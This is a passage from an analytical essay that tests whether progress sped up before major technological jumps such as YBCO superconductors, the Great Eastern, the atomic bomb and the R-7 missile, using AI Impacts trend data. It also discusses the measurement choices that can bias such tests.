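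The standstill before 1986 seems to have helped cause the discovery. Bednorz and Müller recall in their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), that the stalled record persuaded them to give up on the metallic compounds that had held it. Other researchers had kept trying. Theorists expected one more compound in the leading family to reach 31 to 35 kelvin, but by 1981 the best samples had reached only 19. Korzekwa suggests that when existing methods stop improving, researchers generally have to look beyond them. He uses this to explain lesser advances shortly before a major one, but here the stall led directly to the major one.

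Tracking the record for oxides alone would not show a speed-up in those years either. Two oxides had reached 13 kelvin by 1975, and attempts to improve on the more promising one failed.

### When the record stands still

The table has empty cells because the formula divides by zero whenever the record did not move in the earlier window. If the record did not move in either window, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

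Records often stall for long periods. AI Impacts lists plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years in about a century of land speed records, and one of 46 years in structure heights. The 24-year plateau, from 1939 to 1963, includes John Cobb's record of 1947, so deciding what counts as "no progress" takes some judgement. At normal pressure, the superconducting record stalled again at 133 kelvin in 1993 and, according to Sabine's Newsletter, stayed there until a team in Texas reached 151. *High Temperature Superconductivity* reports that the 133-kelvin compound reaches about 164 under very high pressure, so the length of a standstill can depend on which experiments count.

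Drawing a line between successive records to estimate the values in between uses the discovery itself to measure the progress before it. For superconductors, this would turn the standstill from 1974 to 1986 into steady growth of 3.4% a year, well above the 1.3% of the previous two decades, but nobody could have calculated that rate in 1985. Lengthening the windows until each contains a record avoids this mistake, but "just before" then covers a different length of time in each case.

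### The Great Eastern

In judging whether growth in ship size sped up, the main choice is what sort of curve to expect. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship. Korzekwa leaves most record-breaking ships out of his list of major advances, so ship size does not directly test his claim, but it raises the same measurement problems.

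No long series exists for the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses the largest British warships as a stand-in. This seems fair, since the largest ship in the world in 1855 was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. Size is measured in tons of cargo capacity, using an old formula based on a ship's length and width. The warship record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, it would have taken another 419 years to reach the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons. The ship arrived after three, so it was 416 years early. The same calculation using weight gives 407 years.

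But the warships' growth had been speeding up, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted the data well. On a hyperbola, the growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a particular date. For the warships, one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in roughly a straight line that would reach zero in about 1869. Against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by cargo capacity and 13 by weight. The warships' own discontinuities, eleven in capacity and six in weight, disappeared.

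The figure of 11 years is not very informative about the ship, however. On this curve, ships would have gone from the size of the *Great Eastern* to infinite size in less than a month, so a ship ten times as large would also have been about 11 years early. The result also depends on using the cube. If 1/tonnage had fallen in a straight line instead, the *Great Eastern* would have been roughly 110 years early.

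No ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899, none with a larger gross tonnage until 1901, and none with a greater passenger capacity until 1913. These dates contradict both of AI Impacts' curves, since the exponential trend would have put a ship of that size in 2274 and the hyperbola in 1869. Judged by when other builders caught up, the *Great Eastern* was about forty years early. That is probably the most informative of these figures, but nobody could have known it in 1858.

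The acceleration ratio is easier to interpret here than the discontinuity. Just before the *Great Eastern*, the warship data give a ratio of 1.5 with ten-year windows, 12.7 with 20-year windows and 2.0 with 50-year windows. Warship growth had clearly sped up, but how much is very uncertain. The *Great Eastern* would therefore have been a fairly good example for Korzekwa, and leaving ships out slightly weakened his case.

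### Judgement and the freedom to find a pattern

Every discontinuity that AI Impacts reported depends on a "rate of past progress", which its researchers chose by judgement. For each new data point, they decided the shape and starting point of the trend so far. They assumed the trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They then took the average rate between the first and last points of that trend, without fitting a line to the points in between. After one surprising jump, they generally kept the old trend and started a new, faster one only at the third point.

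These rules are sensible for uneven data, but they affect the results. AI Impacts calculated that YBCO was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. It used the average rate from 1911 to 1986, 0.41 kelvin a year, because a single jump in 1986 was not enough to start a new trend. At the rate since the previous record in the early 1970s, YBCO would have been about 60 years early. At the rate for 1986 alone, it would have been about four years early and would not count as a discontinuity.

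AI Impacts acknowledged this and published its rules and spreadsheets. Grace expected many small errors but would have been surprised if the list of ten large, robust events gained or lost more than three.

Readers can correct for choices like these only if they know about them. Suppose growth in some field varies randomly around a constant rate, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, and the yearly variation follows a bell curve. With any one window, the later growth rate still has a 50% chance of being higher than the earlier one. If an analyst tries windows of 5, 10 and 20 years, the three comparisons are statistically independent because each window is twice as long as the one before. The chance that at least one shows a speed-up is therefore 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

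A stricter cutoff helps only partly. If each window has a 10% chance of exceeding the cutoff by coincidence, trying all three raises the risk to 27%, and trying them on two unrelated metrics raises it to 47%. An analyst who reports only the successful combination makes it seem that the coincidence had only a 10% chance of happening. Even an honest analyst can do this, because someone who already believes that progress sped up will naturally consider the window that shows a speedup more reasonable than the others.

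The critic who raised the steam engine argued against Korzekwa's post that anyone free to choose the metric and period can find some smooth trend leading up to any invention, so finding one means nothing. This is correct as a warning about method, but it does not show that Korzekwa searched in this way. However, he gave no rule for choosing metrics or periods that would exclude that possibility.

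### Three ways to limit the freedom

The simplest remedy is to make the choices before looking at the data. A researcher might commit to ten-year windows, logarithms, the first working device as the date of the advance, and a cutoff of 2. Each case then either passes or fails, so hits and misses are easy to count and compare with control dates. But any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and throws away information, since a ratio of 1.9 would count the same as zero. It is also too late to choose a cutoff for the laser or superconductors without knowing which side they fall on, so the method works best for cases that nobody has measured yet.

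Another remedy is to report the results for every reasonable combination of choices. Among superconductors, YBCO passes a cutoff of 1 with all four windows that give a ratio, but passes a cutoff of 2 with only two of them. The 1986 oxide never reaches 2. Unlike a single verdict, the full set of results shows which conclusions hold up and which depend on one choice. Someone must still decide which combinations are reasonable. Many combinations also share most of their data, so ten agreeing results from one technology are much weaker evidence than agreeing results from ten separate technologies.

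A continuous measure needs no cutoff. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) defines acceleration as the second derivative of capability, meaning how quickly the rate of improvement is changing. Even device A accelerates by that definition, so testing Korzekwa's claim would require the second derivative of the logarithm of capability, which is positive only when the growth rate is rising. When records are years apart, the nearest equivalent is the later growth rate minus the earlier one.

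Subtracting also avoids dividing by zero. With five-year windows, growth rose by 8.2 percentage points a year before YBCO. With ten-year windows, it fell by 2.5 points before the 1986 oxide. Researchers could then check whether major advances follow large increases more often than small ones. But differences favour fields that already move fast. A field that goes from 50% to 60% a year gains 10 points, while one that doubles its rate from 1% to 2% gains only one. Researchers using a continuous measure would also still have to choose the window, the scale and the date.

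The remedies work better together. A researcher could fix the window, scale and dating rule in advance, use the difference in growth rates as the main result, and show how much the answer changes with other reasonable choices.

Testing whether faster progress predicts a major advance doesn't require a sharp line between progress that is accelerating and progress that is not. Heavy rain makes floods more likely, although nobody can say exactly how many millimetres make rain heavy. Hydrologists can test that claim by checking whether floods become more frequent as rainfall increases. The claim about progress would be untestable if its supporters could choose the window and metric after seeing the data, because they could then make any result fit. Once those choices are fixed, only cases near the boundary are in doubt. With ten-year windows, the ratio of 1.6 before YBCO is open to argument,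 but the ratio of zero before the 1986 oxide is below any cutoff.

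## Did explosives improve faster before the atomic bomb?

The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the mass of TNT that does the same work as one unit of its own mass. TNT scores 1 by definition, and an explosive with a factor of 2 does the same job at half the weight. The atomic bomb transformed this metric, so it is the natural place to look for a speed-up before 1945. These are the successive records, with commonly published factors:

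| Explosive | Date | Relative effectiveness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder | By about 800 | 0.55 |
| Nitrocellulose | 1845 | 1.10 |
| Nitroglycerin | 1846 | 1.54 |
| Gelignite | 1875 | 1.60 |
| PETN | 1894 | 1.66 |
| HMX | 1930 or the early 1940s | 1.70 |
| Hexanitrobenzene | 1942, if it counts | 1.80 |
| Nagasaki bomb | 1945 | About 4,500 |

HMX has two dates because accounts differ on whether chemists first made it in 1930 or identified it during the Second World War.

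On a logarithmic scale, almost nine-tenths of the improvement in chemical explosives from black powder to hexanitrobenzene came in the 1840s, about a century before the atomic bomb. No explosive had beaten black powder for about a thousand years, and then two discoveries nearly tripled the record in two years. The next 96 years added at most 17%.

The factors are imprecise because they depend on the test, and an explosive can be better at one job than another. Three tests of nitroguanidine, a weaker explosive, give values from 0.95 to 1.04, a spread of about 9%. The improvement from PETN to hexanitrobenzene is only 8%, so even the order of the last three chemical explosives is uncertain. Grace is surely right that this ambiguity hardly matters for the bomb, whose factor is in the thousands.

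Armies were not trying very hard to raise this record either. TNT became a standard military explosive in both world wars, although nitroglycerin was older and one and a half times as powerful. Nitroglycerin is little use in a shell because it can explode when dropped. Slow growth in the record is therefore weak evidence about how much effort people put into explosives as a whole.

### A jump of 7,000 years

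According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), the bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. That trend runs from gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85 in 1942. (Both values differ slightly from those in the table.) This is a 3.7-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or about 0.115% a year. The Nagasaki bomb was about 2,400 times as powerful for its weight as hexanitrobenzene, an improvement that would take about 6,800 years at that rate.

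*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) gave a rounder figure of 6,000 years and also counted how many times the factor had doubled. It had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once.

The earlier trend depends heavily on one medieval data point, gunpowder, but the conclusion holds without it. Progress after 1846 was a little faster than the thousand-year average, so leaving out gunpowder makes the earlier trend faster, but AI Impacts still found a jump of over 3,000 years. A straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene gives a jump of 3.8 million years. An exponential trend that ends at PETN instead of hexanitrobenzene gives about 7,200 years.

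The comparison also understates the atomic bomb's advantage, because its factor is based on the weight of the whole weapon, while the chemical factors are based on the weight of the explosive alone. Britain's Grand Slam, the heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War, weighed 9.9 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 6.5 tonnes of TNT, which gives the whole weapon a factor of 0.66. The Nagasaki bomb's factor was roughly 6,800 times as high.

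### The advance of 1942

Korzekwa had some difficulty thinking of a clear exception to his pattern. He wrote that even nuclear weapons came a few years after "at least one notable advance in conventional explosives", which itself followed decades of slow progress.

He doesn't name the advance, but it is probably hexanitrobenzene. AI Impacts, whose data he used, dates that compound to 1942 and checked that no earlier explosive had a higher factor. His figure of a 20% rise in the energy released per mass of conventional explosive in the century before the bomb also seems to depend on hexanitrobenzene, because AI Impacts' value of 1.85 for it is 20% above nitroglycerin's 1.54. Without hexanitrobenzene, the increase would be 10% if HMX counts and 8% if it doesn't.

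Perhaps nobody made hexanitrobenzene in 1942. German chemists proposed a way to produce it during the war and planned to do so on a semi-industrial scale, but that doesn't show that they made any. It existed by 1966, when crystallographers published its structure. It never became a service explosive. Its sensitivity to light makes it hard to use safely, and as of 2021 no explosive in production contained it.

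A record metric ought to include only what someone has actually achieved, so on this evidence hexanitrobenzene should probably come off the list. The dates happen to divide into two equal windows of 48 years, which makes it easy to see what difference that makes:

| Last record before the bomb | Growth rate, 1846 to 1894 | Growth rate, 1894 to 1942 | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexanitrobenzene (1.80) | 0.16% | 0.17% | 1.1 |
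| HMX (1.70) | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.3 |
| PETN (1.66) | 0.16% | 0% | 0 |

Progress in explosives either continued at about the same rate or slowed down. Even the top row doesn't show a real speed-up, since a small change in any of the factors would push its ratio below 1.

The ratio depends on the length of the windows, as it did for superconductors. With 50-year windows ending in 1945, it is at most 0.2 even if hexanitrobenzene counts, because the earlier window starts in 1845 and includes nitroglycerin. With 20-year windows, the ratio is undefined because nobody set a record between 1905 and 1925. With 10-year windows, the later window contains hexanitrobenzene (1942), the earlier one contains HMX (1930), and the ratio is 2.4.

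That last result would pass a cutoff of 2, and a supporter of the pattern could cite it accurately. But growth rose only from 0.24% a year to 0.57%, and when the earlier rate is that close to zero, almost any improvement produces a large ratio. The result also depends on a compound that may not have existed, an uncertain date for another, and differences in power smaller than the disagreement between tests.

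Korzekwa's remark is easier to defend if the notable advance was RDX. At 1.60, this explosive never held the record. Chemists had known of it since 1898, but it was hardly used before the Second World War. According to ProPublica's *The Bomb That Went Off Twice*, British chemists working on it in 1940 could make only 70 tons a week. American chemists found a better process in 1941, and output reached 500 tons a day, a 50-fold increase. From late 1942 the Allies filled torpedoes and large bombs with Torpex, a mixture based on RDX.

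The explosives that armed forces used improved shortly before the atomic bomb, after a long period with little change. Torpex was 30% to 50% more powerful than TNT, depending on the measure. The speed-up was in mass production and the quality of ordinary fillings, and it did not change the record.

It was also tiny compared with what followed. If chemical explosives had suddenly begun to improve by 3% a year in 1942, compared with 0.16% a year in the late nineteenth century, their acceleration ratio would have been about 19, higher than any of the ratios for superconductors or warships. Even at that rate, they would have taken about 265 years, until 2207, to match the Nagasaki bomb, which was 2,500 times as powerful as hexanitrobenzene.

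Explosives would have had to improve by about 83% a year for the bomb to look as unsurprising as the laser and for the jump to fall below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Light intensity grew almost that fast for a few years before the argon flash, but chemical explosives could not have improved that much. Even the best chemical explosive made since 1945 has an estimated factor of only about 2.4, so nobody could have extrapolated from chemical explosives to the bomb, however sharply their progress had sped up.

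### Bigger bombs and bigger explosions

Bomb size supports the pattern much more strongly. The heaviest bomb Britain dropped in the First World War weighed 1,650 pounds. The Royal Air Force first dropped a 4,000-pound bomb in 1941, later added bombs of 8,000 and 12,000 pounds, and used the 22,000-pound Grand Slam in March 1945. The maximum bomb weight doubled about every 18 years between 1918 and 1941, and about every year and a half between 1941 and 1945.

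If the force of the largest conventional bombs had kept growing at that wartime rate, one would have matched the Nagasaki bomb in about 1964. By this measure, the atomic bomb was only 19 years early. This graph is about as favorable as a graph could be to the claim that the atomic bomb fitted a trend.

The graph would be misleading, though. A conventional bomb with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, built to the same proportions as Grand Slam, would weigh about 30,000 tonnes. Bombs grew because bombers could carry more and because some targets, such as viaducts and submarine pens, needed a very heavy bomb. Neither trend could have continued for long at that rate. The Nagasaki bomb weighed less than half as much as Grand Slam but had about 3,000 times the force.

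The growth in bomb size fits one of Korzekwa's explanations for his pattern, which is that whatever drives the research behind a major advance tends to produce other advances too. His example is war, which makes people more interested in explosives. Grand Slam, RDX and the atomic bomb all had the Second World War in common. If this explains the pattern, then the burst of progress in bombs was partly a sign of a war that people already knew about.

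The size of the largest explosion of any kind gives the opposite result. In December 1917, a ship carrying munitions blew up in the harbour at Halifax, Nova Scotia, with an estimated yield of about 2.9 kilotons, equivalent to 2,900 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb about 20, so the increase on this metric was only five- to sevenfold. No larger explosion seems to have happened in the 28 years between Halifax and the first atomic bomb, so the acceleration ratio with 20-year windows is zero.

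The atomic bomb was seven times as powerful as the Halifax explosion, but Halifax was an accident that took a shipload of explosives. People could already gather enough chemical explosive in one place to wreck part of a city, but they could not put it in an aeroplane. The atomic bomb was militarily important because it combined that much force with a weight that one bomber could carry, so power per kilogram is a better measure of its importance than total force.

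### Cost

In contrast to its power, the bomb's cost was ordinary. AI Impacts estimated how much it cost, in 2014 dollars, to obtain the explosive energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |

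On these figures, the bomb was no improvement. Even with the factories already built, making one more bomb cost 60% more than buying the same energy in TNT.

The data are very weak. The figure of $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot before the Nagasaki mission whether he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The average cost is the $20 billion spent on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, divided among nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each. It would have fallen with each additional bomb.

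AI Impacts dates the TNT price to 1920, but the congressional hearings it cites were about a spending bill for 1918. If the price is from 1918, adjusting for inflation brings TNT to about $14,000 a ton, much closer to the figure for the atomic bomb. The TNT price also covers only the explosive, while the atomic figure covers a finished weapon. Adding the casing, fuse and assembly could easily make the conventional bomb more expensive. It seems safe to conclude only that the two weapons did not differ wildly in cost.

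AI Impacts found too little data to establish an earlier trend in prices, so its price data can't be used to test for a speed-up. Later weapons were apparently much cheaper. A 2013 plan for 3,000 weapons at $60 billion implies roughly $400 per ton, although many of those weapons may have been refurbished rather than new.

One critic of Korzekwa's post complained that people who want to explain away the bomb had looked for a metric on which it was unremarkable and found yield per dollar. The criticism has some merit, since few generals in 1945 would have dismissed the atomic bomb because TNT was as cheap per unit of yield. But AI Impacts looked at cost because some theories of why technology improves smoothly apply much more to value for money than to power per kilogram. A jump in cost-effectiveness would therefore have been stronger evidence against those theories.

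The similar cost may not be a coincidence. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the bomb could have been far cheaper if the United States had been willing to wait. In wartime it made sense to keep paying for speed until the bomb was only about as good value as older weapons. Around half the cost came from trying several methods of producing the bomb's material in parallel, and other countries' later programmes were much cheaper. Grace calls these guesses, but they would explain why a weapon thousands of times as powerful came out at roughly the old price.

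### Why the first bomb was already powerful

The first versions of most technologies are poor. If the first nuclear weapons had been hardly better than TNT and had then improved, explosives would have advanced rapidly for some years before anyone had a bomb that could destroy a city. The bomb might then have looked like a clear example of progress speeding up before a major advance. Whether it fits that pattern therefore depends partly on why there was no weak early version.

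Much of the answer is that chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from the atomic nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. In the figures Grace collected, a kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules and a kilogram of uranium about 80 million, or some 17 million times as much. Her list has nothing in the wide gap between the best chemical fuels and the weakest nuclear source. The Nagasaki bomb's factor of 4,500 was far higher than any chemical explosive's, though it was only about one four-thousandth of what uranium could in theory deliver for its weight.

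The first version of the bomb was poor by nuclear standards. *kilotons per kilogram* (2013), a blog post about the force nuclear weapons deliver for their weight, describes the Hiroshima weapon as "a very crude nuclear bomb". According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best factor had reached about 5 million by 1960, another thousandfold improvement in 15 years.

However, a more powerful source of energy does not guarantee a large first improvement, and Grace gives the first jet cars as an example. Engineers usually introduce a new method as soon as it works at all, and the first nuclear weapons could have used nuclear energy too inefficiently to be any better than TNT.

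Grace's explanation is that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. She argues that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and had spent a little on them every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that this is not really true, because nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily weak. The Davy Crockett, an American weapon of the 1960s, had a yield of only 10 or 20 tons of TNT, less than some conventional explosions. He suggested three possible reasons why no such weapon came before 1945: a full-strength bomb was not much harder to make than a weak one, the material was extremely scarce, and the armed forces wanted something powerful.

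Another commenter replied that Grace was writing about power per kilogram, and on that metric the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. The warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was hundreds of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. The commenter added that the disagreement depended on whether a weak weapon would have been significantly easier to build in the 1940s. If it would have been just as difficult, nobody would have bothered, so it might as well have been impossible. Neither side settled this. Grace later referred readers to Gwern's comment when she listed the threshold among the possible causes of the jump.

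Grace herself had given a reason not to make too much of the threshold. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. She calculated that even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger throughout those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress at the old rate every year. The threshold can explain why the record rose in one step instead of several, but the total rise came from the difference between chemical and nuclear energy and would have been just as large without a threshold.

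A gradual rise in explosive power between 1938 and 1945 would have given forecasters a few years' warning in the explosives record, but the threshold may have removed that warning. Before 1938, the record would have given no warning with or without the threshold.

Scarcity and urgency also discouraged a weak first version. Korzekwa argues that the Manhattan Project had to produce something useful quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Without those constraints, he thinks, they would probably have built at least one test device useless as a weapon. The timing added to the pressure, because physicists came to believe that nuclear weapons were possible only in about 1939, when the weapons were already worth pursuing on a huge scale and the largest war in history was beginning. Grace found no connection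 between the discovery and the war, and thought the timing was probably a coincidence.

A critic of Korzekwa's post strongly disagreed about the test device. He argued that obtaining the material was the hardest part and that once a team had enough for any explosion, making a weaker one would have saved nothing. He added that governments later had to do an enormous amount of research to make nuclear weapons weak enough to compare with conventional bombs.

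Korzekwa answered that he meant a much larger and heavier device, not necessarily a weaker one. The critic replied that the Hiroshima bomb already was the heavy, inefficient prototype, and it had still outclassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point but noted that the bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which was too expensive for casual experiments. He contrasted it with the laser, which he thought improved on ordinary light by at least as much as the atomic bomb improved on conventional bombs. The first laser was of little use, but it didn't need to be good because trying again was cheap.

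Both may be right, because they explain different things. Cost and secrecy help explain why the first bomb was light enough for an aircraft to carry, but they explain much less of the jump in the record. A device with the force of the Nagasaki bomb and ten times its weight would have been useless to the air force, but its factor would still have been 450. At the rate of progress AI Impacts measured, that is about 4,800 years ahead of hexanitrobenzene.

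## Was the faster progress in nuclear physics instead?

Progress in conventional explosives gave almost no warning of the atomic bomb. But the bomb's energy came from the atomic nucleus, so nuclear physics may be a better place to look for faster progress. A precursor metric measures progress in the science or technology behind an advance, and it may differ from the metric that the advance later transforms.

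The table shows the main steps towards the bomb. Most of the dates come from *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery that a uranium nucleus can split in two.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Henri Becquerel discovers radioactivity |
| 1911 | Ernest Rutherford discovers the atomic nucleus |
| 1919 | Rutherford reports breaking up nitrogen nuclei |
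| 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron; John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium with a particle accelerator |
| 1934 | Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie make ordinary elements radioactive; Enrico Fermi's group finds that slow neutrons change nuclei more readily than fast ones |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find barium in uranium they have bombarded with neutrons; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it as fission |
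| March and April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find that fission releases more neutrons |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team achieves the first sustained chain reaction |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |

Discoveries seem to have come faster in the 1930s. The table lists four in the ten years before fission and one in the ten years before that. With 15-year windows, the count rises from two to four, but with five-year windows, it is two in both periods. The count also depends on who makes the list. Historians choose discoveries partly because they know what those discoveries led to, so a list of steps towards the bomb will tend to include more from the years closer to it.

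Some of the apparent progress was also a mistake. When Fermi's group bombarded uranium in 1934, it split some of the nuclei without realizing it, and Fermi thought he had made a new element heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that the products might be lighter fragments, but few people listened. Over the next four years, chemists tried to identify as many as 16 radioactive products and attributed ten of them to elements heavier than uranium. A forecaster counting new elements would have mistaken this for rapid progress.

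The pace clearly increased after the discovery of fission. Frisch confirmed it by experiment on 13 January 1939, and at least four American laboratories and one in Paris followed within weeks. This burst of research supports Korzekwa's pattern if the advance is the bomb, which came later, but not if it is fission, which came first. Either way, it was a warning of the bomb, but a forecaster outside the project could not have followed it for long. Publications on fission became less frequent in late 1939 because of the war, and by mid-1940 American physicists were keeping their results secret, so a count of published papers could have shown a slowdown just as the work was becoming most serious.

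### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators provide a proper series of measurements. They use electromagnetic fields to drive particles to high speeds, and physicists developed them around 1930 largely to bombard the nuclei of heavier elements. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) examines the energy of the particles, the energy available in their collisions, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. It treats each as a single exponential trend and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

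If growth was exponential throughout, the acceleration ratio before fission was about 1. But the pace can change within a decade even when the trend over many decades looks smooth, and AI Impacts gives no separate growth rate for the 1930s. Accelerators were also too new in 1938 to compare their previous ten years of progress with the ten years before that.

Even a clear speed-up in accelerator energies would have been weak evidence about the bomb. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford explained why accelerators were a poor source of power. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. With protons of a million electron volts each, it took about 100 trillion electron volts to release 17 million. The process would have had to be about six million times as efficient to break even.

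Fission avoided this problem because a neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. Slow neutrons split uranium best, so high energies were unnecessary. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard got the neutrons for his experiments from rented radium.

### What physicists expected

People had discussed atomic weapons for decades. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives far more powerful than any then known. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into his novel *The World Set Free*, and Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the idea to one of Soddy's books. But nobody knew how to release the energy on demand, and forecasts varied widely. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was certain that people would control atomic energy, either soon or in a century. Two years later,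 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it only after people had travelled to the Moon.

In September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". He limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available, and on those terms he was right. Three American scientists agreed with him in the press. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, was less sure and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

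Leading physicists did not become more hopeful as knowledge grew. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more they learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Bohr knew about the discoveries of 1932 and 1934, so his pessimism is strong evidence that faster progress in nuclear physics was not an obvious warning. Rutherford was more open to the possibility by then. In the lecture where he dismissed accelerators, he also said that slow neutrons offered new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy.

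In a recollection quoted by The New York Review of Books, Szilard said he realized what was missing while crossing a London street in 1933. An element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction, because each reaction would provide the neutrons for more. He applied for patents from 1934 and assigned the chain-reaction idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau similarly said in 1934 that atomic energy would be feasible if someone found a neutron reaction that released further neutrons.

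However, Szilard did not know which element would work. He wrongly favoured beryllium and later had hopes for indium. At the end of 1938, after indium had failed too, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Hahn and Strassmann had just found barium in uranium they had irradiated with neutrons. A month later, Szilard cabled London asking the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020) goes a little too far in arguing that nobody could have foreseen nuclear weapons from the discovery of radioactivity, the nucleus or the neutron. Szilard and Landau had described the kind of reaction needed, but they could not foresee whether any element would react that way. Hahn later recalled that physicists had considered it impossible to split a heavy nucleus into lighter ones. Badash and colleagues conclude that the optimists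 had all expected known processes to become more efficient, rather than expecting a new phenomenon.

Opinions changed quickly once fission was known. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, at first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw an experiment that showed it, and he was soon talking about bombs.

Fermi, one of the world's leading experts on neutrons, was slower to change his mind. Around 1 February 1939, Szilard suggested keeping fission research secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. In March, after experiments had shown that fission released more neutrons, he agreed to delay publication.

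Many physicists still doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. In April 1939 Bohr said that separating enough of the rare form of uranium "would take the entire efforts of a country". British interest revived only in spring 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than others had thought. Hans Bethe at first considered the bomb project a waste of effort, though he later joined it.

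The discovery of fission gave informed people about six and a half years' notice that a bomb might be possible. Most of that warning came from this single, unexpected discovery. Bohr, at least, had seen no sign of it in the faster research of the preceding years.

### Aircraft and long-range missiles

In other cases, watching a precursor metric would have worked much better. Aircraft improved for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the aircraft had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships.

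John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, in a modified bomber that averaged 106 knots, about four times the liner record. AI Impacts calculates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The liner record had not risen since 1909, so it showed no speedup before the jump.

Aircraft had improved rapidly in the meantime. In 1903 they could fly less than a thousand feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Their range grew more than 8,000-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 15 months. Their speed grew by roughly 9% a year, compared with 1.7% for record-holding steamships. A forecaster who followed both could have seen that aircraft would eventually cross the ocean and be much faster than ships when they did.

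People at the time were watching for a non-stop transatlantic flight. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for one before the First World War delayed the attempts. In May 1919, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown succeeded, an American seaplane crossed in stages. It took 23 days and stopped six times, so it was much slower than a liner, but it showed that a non-stop flight was close.

Long-range missiles were a similar case. The Soviet R-7 became the first to fly an intercontinental distance in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, which was a jump over the previous record, held by an aircraft, equal to roughly 500 years of progress at past rates. Aircraft speeds had been rising faster than before, with the record going from 174 knots in 1938 to 288 in 1945, or about 7% a year. But even at that rate,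 aircraft would not have matched the missile until about 1994.

The jump was so large because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it cannot go far without going fast. If the curvature of the Earth and the resistance of the air are ignored, the horizontal speed needed to travel a distance R is

v = √(gR/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this gives about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of 7,000. A missile slow enough to avoid a jump of a hundred years would have travelled at less than 2,314 knots and, according to AI Impacts, would have come down within 300 kilometres. As with the critical mass in nuclear weapons, there could be no feeble first version on this metric.

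Grace argues that someone watching rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump. If rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, they would eventually be fast enough to cross the ocean, and the record would jump when they first crossed it. She does not name anyone who made this forecast, but the R-7's designers must have expected something like it, because they originally planned for 13,000 knots.

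Both forecasts were possible because the new technology already worked, and forecasters could measure its performance and knew how much it needed to improve. Nuclear physics before 1939 met none of these conditions. No device released more energy than it used, and nobody knew which reaction to improve.

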